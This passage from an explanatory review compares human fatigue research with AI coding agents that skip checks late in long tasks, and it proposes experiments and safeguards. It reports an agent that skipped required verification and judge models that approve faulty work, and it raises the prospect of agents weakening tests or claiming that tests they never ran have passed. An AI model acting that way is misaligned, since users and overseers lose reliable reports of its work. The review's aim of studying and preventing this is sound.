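These figures measure results rather than how often agents checked. They leave out runs that had already failed, which might be the ones where checking lapsed. Even so, they are hard to explain if agents simply become careless with time. Agents in the FeatureArc runs usually did check their work, but not well enough. Most stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

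### What could make agents check less later on?

A language model chooses each action by processing the trajectory so far, or as much of it as fits in its context window. In a long run, thousands of lines of output may follow an instruction to test everything before finishing, and the model may make less use of that instruction. Luo and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 made better use of extra steps when they cleared its old messages and had it reread its own notes.

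In FeatureArc, a long history had modest effects. Success on new behaviour was about five or six percentage points lower when the software had condensed the agent's history to save space, after roughly adjusting for the number of actions. *Finding the Right Fit* found such condensing in only one of 63 terminal tasks, so lost history can't explain most of the missing final checks there.

*Think or Remember* (2026) comes closest to the after-effect experiments on people. Agents worked on new tasks either with a fresh history or with the history of earlier tasks still in view. The researchers also varied whether the agent's past reasoning stayed in the record:

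| | Fresh history | Carried history | Cost with carried history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning kept | 30 of 96 tasks solved | 17 of 96 | 60% of fresh |
| Reasoning dropped | 26 of 96 tasks solved | 13 of 96 | 43% of fresh |

After earlier work, the agents used fewer resources on a new task and did worse at it, as a tired person might. But the drop in resource use could reflect fewer checks, less reasoning or giving up sooner. An earlier task still in the context can also mislead an agent about the new one, which is different from fatigue.

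**Copying its own mistakes and habits.** Long tasks are harder to complete without error even if an agent never gets worse. With a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without error, but only a 37% chance of completing 100:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts for a long, simple task, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy on individual steps still fell as the task went on. Models also made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the history, though models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to this.

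*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly reports that an agent's accuracy per step never recovers after its first error. But in real work, an error also leaves behind a wrong file or a false belief, which can cause later mistakes even if the agent doesn't copy the first one.

The most direct evidence about checks comes from *Experience Rot* (2026). Six models did the same tasks after different histories, each containing an earlier task whose method had since gone out of date. The researchers recorded how often an agent read back what it had stored after its first attempt to write it:

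| Earlier task in the history | Agents that read back | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own work | 30% | 46% |
| Written by researchers, with a read-back | 84% | 88% |
| Written by researchers, without a read-back | 17% | 58% |

The tasks were the same, so the large difference between the last two rows comes from the history. The agents copied the procedure in that history, including its omissions. An agent that skips one check may therefore become more likely to skip the next. But copying should preserve good habits too, so it can't explain why an agent that has checked its work all along would stop.

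Most agents have a limit on time or steps, and one that is close to its limit may not have room for a final test. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) shows that such limits can matter. It restarted ten runs from various points, sometimes with only the remaining steps and sometimes with a full new allowance. With the full allowance, the point at which the task was lost moved later in four runs and earlier in none.

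In *PhysCodeGym* (2026), agents built simulated scenes in the 3D program Blender and could start it only a limited number of times, which limited how often they could check their work. When its simulation of wine being poured aborted, Claude Code changed some settings but never ran the new version successfully, even though its instructions explicitly required verification. The finished animation had missing frames.

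An agent might also do less work because of what it has read about its budget, even when it has plenty left. None of these experiments tests this by changing the stated budget while keeping the real one fixed. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* comes close by comparing instructions that state a budget for the work with instructions that let the agent judge how much work is proportionate. But it studies unnecessary checking rather than checks skipped late in a task.

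Developers often train coding agents by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. In Tang, Tao and colleagues' *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it didn't, regardless of how the agent reached it. Later in training, the model ran fewer tests of its own, although it had a testing tool and received reminders to use it.

That is what we would expect if training didn't reward checks directly. But rewarding results still rewards checks indirectly, because a check that leads to a repair raises the chance of passing. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are wrong, and checking leads it to repair a quarter of those. Checking then adds 10 percentage points to its success rate. If the model improves until only 20% are wrong, the same checking adds 5. The model may come to check less partly because checking adds less to its success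 rate. To show that the reward was responsible, researchers would need to train a second copy that was also rewarded for checks.

Training can make an agent check too little throughout a run. But because training happens before the task begins, a difference between early and late checking must come from something that changes during the run, such as a growing history or a shrinking budget.

### How far does Hockey's model carry over?

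The model has several parts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

| Part of Hockey's model | Nearest finding in agents | What would support a real match |
|---|---|---|
| People protect the main result and let lesser duties slip | Some runs pass the scored tests without proper checks | The same agent keeping its score but dropping checks as demands rise |
| An adjustable effort budget | Users can choose how much work an agent puts in | The agent changing its own limit as the goal gains or loses value |
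| An effort monitor | Agents sometimes notice an error or a loop and change course | An internal signal of required effort that changes the agent's methods when researchers alter it |
| Effort feels unpleasant | None | Evidence of a cost to the agent beyond time and computation |
| Fatigue that rest relieves | Worse results with old history in view | Recovery after a pause, with the history unchanged |

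The evidence for the comparison is strongest in the first two rows. Badertdinov and Golubev compared runs of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, at different effort settings. The model looked over its changes after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest. It ran tests almost as often at the lowest setting, an average of 4.7 times compared with 5.4 at the highest. At low effort, the agent kept testing but mostly skipped the final review, much as the operator keeps the reactor steady but ignores the second gauge.

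However, a user chose the effort setting, whereas Hockey's operator decides for herself how hard to try. We would also need to know that the agent solved as many tasks at the low setting before calling this protection of the main result.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that Hockey's basic trade-off doesn't depend on feelings. Any worker with limited resources has a reason to cut back on unscored duties when only one result counts. The comparison would be useful because it gives us a reason to look for losses in work that the score leaves out. But the same reasoning applies to a company that cuts maintenance to meet a sales target, and a pattern found in such different systems is very weak evidence about the mechanism inside any one of them.

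The evidence for an effort monitor is mixed. Successful agents in Zhao and colleagues' study responded to at least one sign of error in 92% of runs, so they have some ability to compare results with goals and correct course. Failed agents did so before the point of no recovery in only 37% of runs. In 68 of the 95 multi-agent failures, the trajectory contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7.

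In 94.9% of the FeatureArc stages that followed a failed one, agents never noticed the earlier failure. Claude Opus 5.5 devoted 15.0% of its actions to testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a passed one. In Hockey's model, a person who found routine control failing would try harder or lower the goal. We see no sign of an effort monitor in agents here, but the results don't rule one out, since a person who hadn't noticed the problem would carry on too.

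The comparison with human fatigue is weakest when it comes to rest. If an engineer saves an agent's full history and resumes an hour later with the same model and settings, the model receives the same input as it would have without the pause, unless something in that input reveals the time. It therefore has the same chance of choosing each action. An hour's break changes a tired nurse even if she remembers everything about her shift. Clearing an agent's history may improve its work, but that is more like handing the job to a colleague with a page of notes than letting the agent rest.

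If an agent wrote that it was tired of testing, that would be weak evidence of fatigue, because language models learn from human writing, in which people say such things after long work. Less checking is an unreliable sign of fatigue even in people, since the sleepy operators in Berlin checked more. For now, Hockey's model is useful for deciding what to measure in agents, but it doesn't explain the results well.

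### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would place the same job early or late in a run and change one possible cause at a time. Researchers could give an agent ten small programming jobs, each in a fresh copy of a program so that a mistake in one can't affect the next. The job being compared would come second in half of the runs and ninth in the others. It should have a tempting fix that repairs the reported fault but breaks something else, which the full tests would reveal.

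The main measure would be whether the agent runs those tests after its last edit to that job. Researchers would separately record whether the code passes hidden tests and whether the agent reports its checks truthfully. They would then vary these conditions:

- **History length.** Some agents would see long, irrelevant documents before an early job, and others a shortened history before a late one.
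- **History content.** The earlier jobs would show careful work, untested edits or mistakes, in histories of equal length.
- **Stated budget.** The agent would read that it had plenty of steps left or only a few, while the real limit stayed the same and out of reach.
- **Cost of checking.** The full tests would take either one quick command or several slow ones.
- **Scoring.** The agent would read either that only the final code counted or that checks counted too.

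The possible causes make different predictions:

| Cause | When checking should fall | What should close the gap between early and late jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | After a lot of text, even irrelevant text before an early job | A shorter history |
| Copying | After untested edits or mistakes, whatever the length | A history of careful work |
| Beliefs about the budget | When few steps seem to remain, early or late | Reading that plenty remain |
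| Training on results alone | Throughout the run, when checks don't count | Nothing, because this cause alone predicts no gap |
| Compensatory control | After demanding work, mainly for costly checks that don't count, while the code still passes | A stronger reason to value the check |

Comparing fast and slow tests would help to distinguish between causes of skipped checks that otherwise produce similar behavior. If agents skip checks because they believe they are running out of steps, a test's slowness should deter them most when few steps seem to remain. If they are repeating what they did earlier in the task, the test's speed should make little difference. An agent trained to economize might avoid slow tests equally throughout the task.

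The scoring condition needs a control because a message saying that checks count toward the score is also a recent reminder to check, which might help an agent that had lost track of an old instruction. Another group should therefore see an equally recent reminder to test the code, with no mention of scoring. Experiments that offer tired people a late reward need a similar control.

Instructions can't undo training, so testing the training explanation requires a separate comparison. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for results and the other for both results and appropriate checks. If both copies checked less in later jobs, the reward would not explain the decline.

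If agents tested 80% of early jobs and 70% of late ones, the experiment would need about 290 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need almost twice as many per group to show that a change in conditions had closed the gap. It should also include many different jobs, because a result from hundreds of runs on one job might apply only to that job.

Testing for compensatory control also requires comparing the effects of easy and demanding earlier work. Researchers could roughly estimate how demanding each job is by measuring how often a fresh copy of the model fails it. They would then match the easy and demanding histories for length, number of visible mistakes, amount of checking and stated budget. If harder earlier jobs still made the agent drop laborious, unscored checks while its code kept passing, the other explanations in the table would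 not easily account for this. Researchers would then have a good reason to look inside the model for something like an effort monitor.

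## How can a hidden drop in checking be found and prevented?

A steady score on the main task can hide dropped checks, so finding them requires another measure. Earle quotes a 1968 example from Warren Teichner. Men in air at 100°F (38°C) may show little rise in internal body temperature. An observer who measured only that might conclude that the heat put no strain on them, even though they were sweating more and blood flow to their skin had increased. A plant manager who looks only at a reactor's temperature record can make the same mistake.

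### What to measure in people

The cheapest method is to score the secondary tasks. The plant already has the operator's log and the times she acknowledged alarms, so it can find gaps and delays without new equipment. Scoring will miss checks that leave no record, such as a glance at the second gauge. It also changes the behavior it measures, because once operators know that the manager counts gaps in the log, the log matters more to them, and they may put less effort into other tasks.

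Recording which information the operator consults measures checking more directly. In the Hull sleep experiment, the record of clicks showed a drop in checking that the main score did not. But clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less when they have to click to see a reading than they would on an ordinary panel.

Asking people about effort can reveal strain in someone who has kept up every task, but it reveals little about whether that person's work has changed. Earle describes a 1928 study in which Albert Poffenberger had people do simple mental tasks for about five and a half hours and found no apparent relation between how much their output fell and how their feelings changed. Earle and colleagues measured effort with a single question and recommended that future studies add blood pressure and heart rate variability. Those measures are harder to bias than a rating,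 but they can't show what the effort was for.

A probe task after work, such as the fault-finding puzzle, may show that operators are reluctant to make further effort. But it can't identify which check an operator dropped during the shift, and it comes too late to prevent harm. Short probes during the shift would come sooner, but switching tasks may itself refresh people.

### Inserting artificial faults

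None of these methods shows whether the operator would have found a fault. Airports test this directly with threat image projection. The X-ray system occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote Donald Broadbent discussing it in 1964 for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

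The inserted images can reveal an otherwise hidden decline, because real bombs are far too rare to give a detection rate. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study in which officers' detection rate fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The drop was 2% at first and then accelerated.

Detecting such a small change takes a lot of data. If the true rate fell from 90% to 88%, researchers would need about 3,800 inserted images from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results over time, using a large library of threats, and allowing for how hard each image is, since a gun seen end-on in a crowded bag is much harder to spot than the same gun lying flat in an empty one.

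An officer may miss an inserted image because they didn't look at that part of the bag, looked without recognising the gun, or were unsure and let it pass. The miss alone doesn't show which of these happened, but an eye tracker could help identify the first and a count of false alarms could help with the last. Some inserted images also look artificial, which is why Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested officers on images from an international airport. An officer who learns to spot the artificial look could score well on inserted guns and still miss real ones.

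The method also partly remedies the drop in checking, because it makes threats more common and gives officers feedback. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation in which people watched several security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were only two, but 25% when threats were more frequent.

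The same approach could help the control-room operator. In the earlier example, about 55% of nights contained no fault for the second gauge to reveal. If the plant inserted harmless artificial faults in 5% of cycles, that share would fall to about 12%, and she would have less reason to think checking is a waste of time. However, she might start to treat a real disagreement between the gauges as another test.

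### Letting people choose the order of their work

In Hockey's model, fatigue depends on effort, and people can limit their effort if they control how they work. Hockey and Earle (2006) tested this in *Control over the scheduling of simulated office work* with two experiments, each with two hours of simulated office work.

In such an experiment, people who choose their own schedule may also choose easier work. Hockey and Earle dealt with this problem by matching participants in pairs and yoking one partner's schedule to the other's. One partner had high control and decided when to do each task. The other had low control and had to follow the schedule the first had produced. For example, if the first person answered letters, updated a spreadsheet, then returned to the letters, the second had to do the same jobs in the same order.

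In the first experiment, lack of control was associated with greater fatigue among people who worked harder. That comparison is open to doubt because people who work harder may differ in other ways, such as caring more about the result, so the researchers set up separate groups with high and low workloads for the second experiment. As Hockey and Earle had predicted, heavy work had less effect on people who controlled their schedules, as measured by reported fatigue and most of the secondary tasks and after-effects.

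This is some of the best evidence that changing working conditions can reduce latent decrements, not just reveal them. But yoking doesn't make the two partners' work fully equivalent. The chooser can move to an easy job when she feels tired and save a hard one until she feels ready, while her partner gets the same breaks from hard work at times that may not suit him. The chooser also knows what is coming next. The benefit might therefore come from good timing or predictability rather than from control itself.

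Researchers could test this by having people follow a schedule they had chosen a week earlier but could no longer change. The order would suit their general preferences, and they would know it in advance. If they still became more tired than people choosing freely, control at the moment of work would seem to matter.

Control doesn't always help. *Relative effects of demand and control* reports a 60-person experiment designed to separate the effects of demand from those of control. High demand had harmful effects on people's bodies, feelings and performance, but control had few overall effects. This may be compatible with Hockey and Earle's finding that control mattered most through its effect on heavy work. What people control may also matter. In the Hull simulator, freedom to look at any reading didn't help sleepy people identify faults.

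### Do breaks bring the checks back?

A break could restore an operator's ability to check, or just her willingness. Patricia Albulescu and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less. After a break, people felt more energetic and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation. The average gain in performance was half as large and not statistically significant, though longer breaks helped performance more.

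Even the effect of a break on reported fatigue varies. Reported fatigue dropped significantly after a break in *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* but stayed the same in *Enhanced cardiac vagal tone in mental fatigue*.

Compensatory control is one reason breaks might do little for performance scores. If people are already protecting the main result, a break can't improve it much, and the benefit should appear in effort or secondary tasks instead. Leung (2006), in *Neurophysiological Correlates of Performance and Fatigue in Study of Mental Workload*, similarly suggested that studies of break schedules in data entry may have given inconsistent results because the work was undemanding and the behavioural measures weren't sensitive enough.

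A hospital could test whether breaks restore checking by counting checks shortly before and after a break, which keeps the time of day almost the same. Andersson's team compared telephone nurses' decisions this way in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The closest evidence so far that breaks restore checking is the extra hand cleaning that Dai's team found after longer breaks between shifts.

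### What a checklist can and can't enforce

A break may make the operator more willing to look at the second gauge. A rule that she must look before she can continue doesn't depend on her willingness. But the rule doesn't increase her capacity, so if she is already at her limit, it may just shift the drop in performance to another part of the job.

Most checklists fall between a reminder and a rule. The best-known evidence comes from surgery, where Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, but the study had no comparison group, so other improvements might have contributed. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomized the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

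The results were much weaker when a whole region adopted surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after they introduced checklists. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklists almost every time, but a completed form doesn't prove that staff did the checks.

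Key Dismukes and Ben Berman (2010) watched airline crews on 60 flights and recorded 899 departures from procedure, 194 of them involving checklists. Pilots sometimes gave the correct response to an item without looking at the control or instrument it named. Saying "set" takes almost no effort, and the habit rarely causes trouble because the item is nearly always set.

A control-room operator could tick a box marked "second gauge checked" without looking at the gauge. If the plant asked her to type in the reading instead, she could copy it from the main gauge, because the two usually agree. A better design would hide the main reading until she had entered the second one. She would then have to look at the second gauge or make up a number, and the computer could compare the two readings.

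### Making AI agents check their work

The software that runs an AI agent can enforce a rule more strictly than a plant can. It can reject a program until the tests have run after the last edit, and it can read the result directly from the test software, so the agent gains nothing by claiming that tests it never ran have passed. An instruction is weaker, as the failed wine-pouring animation showed.

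Proof that tests ran doesn't show that the program works. In the FeatureArc experiments, a strict rule would have let through the many stages that passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. An agent might also weaken the tests to satisfy the rule, so the software should run a copy of them that the agent can't edit.

A second model can look for faults that the tests miss. If it starts with a fresh context, its history contains no skipped checks for it to copy. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model compare two attempts at the same task and score each. A typical model judge gives one whole-number score, and on a set of terminal tasks this produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged the likely scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 16 would give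 a score of 15.4.

With one possible score level, the verifier ranked the successful attempt above the failed one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finer scores raised this to 77.5%, and combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%. In one pair, an agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent built a new database and never checked its query against the real one, an omission the verifier detected.

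Choosing the better of two attempts is easier than deciding whether a single attempt is good enough. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges of agents that used websites, computers and robots. The judges tended to approve faulty work, which the researchers call agreement bias, and sometimes produced reasoning to justify a wrong approval. In the worst cases, they detected only 50% of failures.

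The bias persisted across more than 28 ways of asking for a judgment, even when the agent and the judge used different models. It grew with the gap in ability between the agent and the judge. Majority voting helped little because most of the votes were biased in the same direction.

Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the review into two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the starting screen, and describes what a good attempt should involve. It then assesses the agent's actions against that description. This raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. With 40 faulty attempts, raising detection from 50% to 75% would cut the number wrongly approved from 20 to 10. The same idea could help a human reviewer, who might otherwise read a colleague's confident account before thinking about what should have been checked.

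### When should an agent start again?

Li, Yu and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*, August 2026) asked agents to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They tested five models on three sets of questions. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the higher final confidence about 85% of the time. Halfway through the runs, none of the signals they tested identified the successful one more than 60% of the time, where 50% is chance.

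An agent's early confidence did not reliably predict its final result because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. An agent that was only 55% sure while looking for a headmaster under one description might find him a few steps later under a different one. The researchers therefore recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence is low.

In their tests, an agent restarted whenever it finished with less than 90% confidence, for up to ten attempts. Each new attempt began with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers than stopping to reflect whenever confidence fell during a run, for both models and on all three sets of questions.

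The cut-off has to be high because agents are overconfident. On the longer runs, their average final confidence was 65%, but only 31% of those runs were correct. Across the whole experiment, a 90% cut-off would flag about 53 of every 100 runs: 47 failures and 6 correct runs. It would miss another 15 failures because the agent was confident in its wrong answer.

Coding may need a different policy. Halfway through a set of terminal tasks, the corresponding figures for three models were between 66% and 78%, so early doubt was more informative. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because an early mistake stays in the files, whereas an abandoned web search does no damage. They compared restarts with mid-run reflection only on research questions. Low confidence also doesn't measure skipped checks, since an agent can be unsure after checking everything or be confident without checking anything.

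### Matching the remedy to the cause

Some remedies work only for particular causes:

| Why checking drops | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| A tired person no longer finds the check worth the effort | A break, more control over the work or a reason to value the check | A reminder, if she already knows she is skipping it |
| A person has learned that the check rarely finds anything | Inserted faults, or feedback on what she missed | Rest |
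| A person forgets | A checklist or a prompt at the right moment | A reward for working harder |
| A person has too much to do | Less work, or an easier check | A compulsory check on its own |
| An agent makes less use of an old instruction | Repeating it just before the agent submits | A larger budget |
| An agent copies earlier omissions | A history that includes checks, or a fresh start | A larger budget |
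| An agent acts as if it has few steps left | Reserving steps for the tests and telling it so | A shorter history with the same stated budget |
| Training rewarded only results | Rewarding appropriate checks as well | A fresh start |

A compulsory check and an independent review can catch faults whatever the cause, so they are sensible first steps when nobody knows why checking has dropped. For an agent, they mainly require more time and computation. For the operator, the burden depends on the cause. If she was simply forgetting the second gauge, she can probably manage the extra effort. If she was skipping it to cope with four alarms at once, she will have to draw that effort from elsewhere, so the plant should watch the log and the alarm times closely in the weeks after the rule begins.
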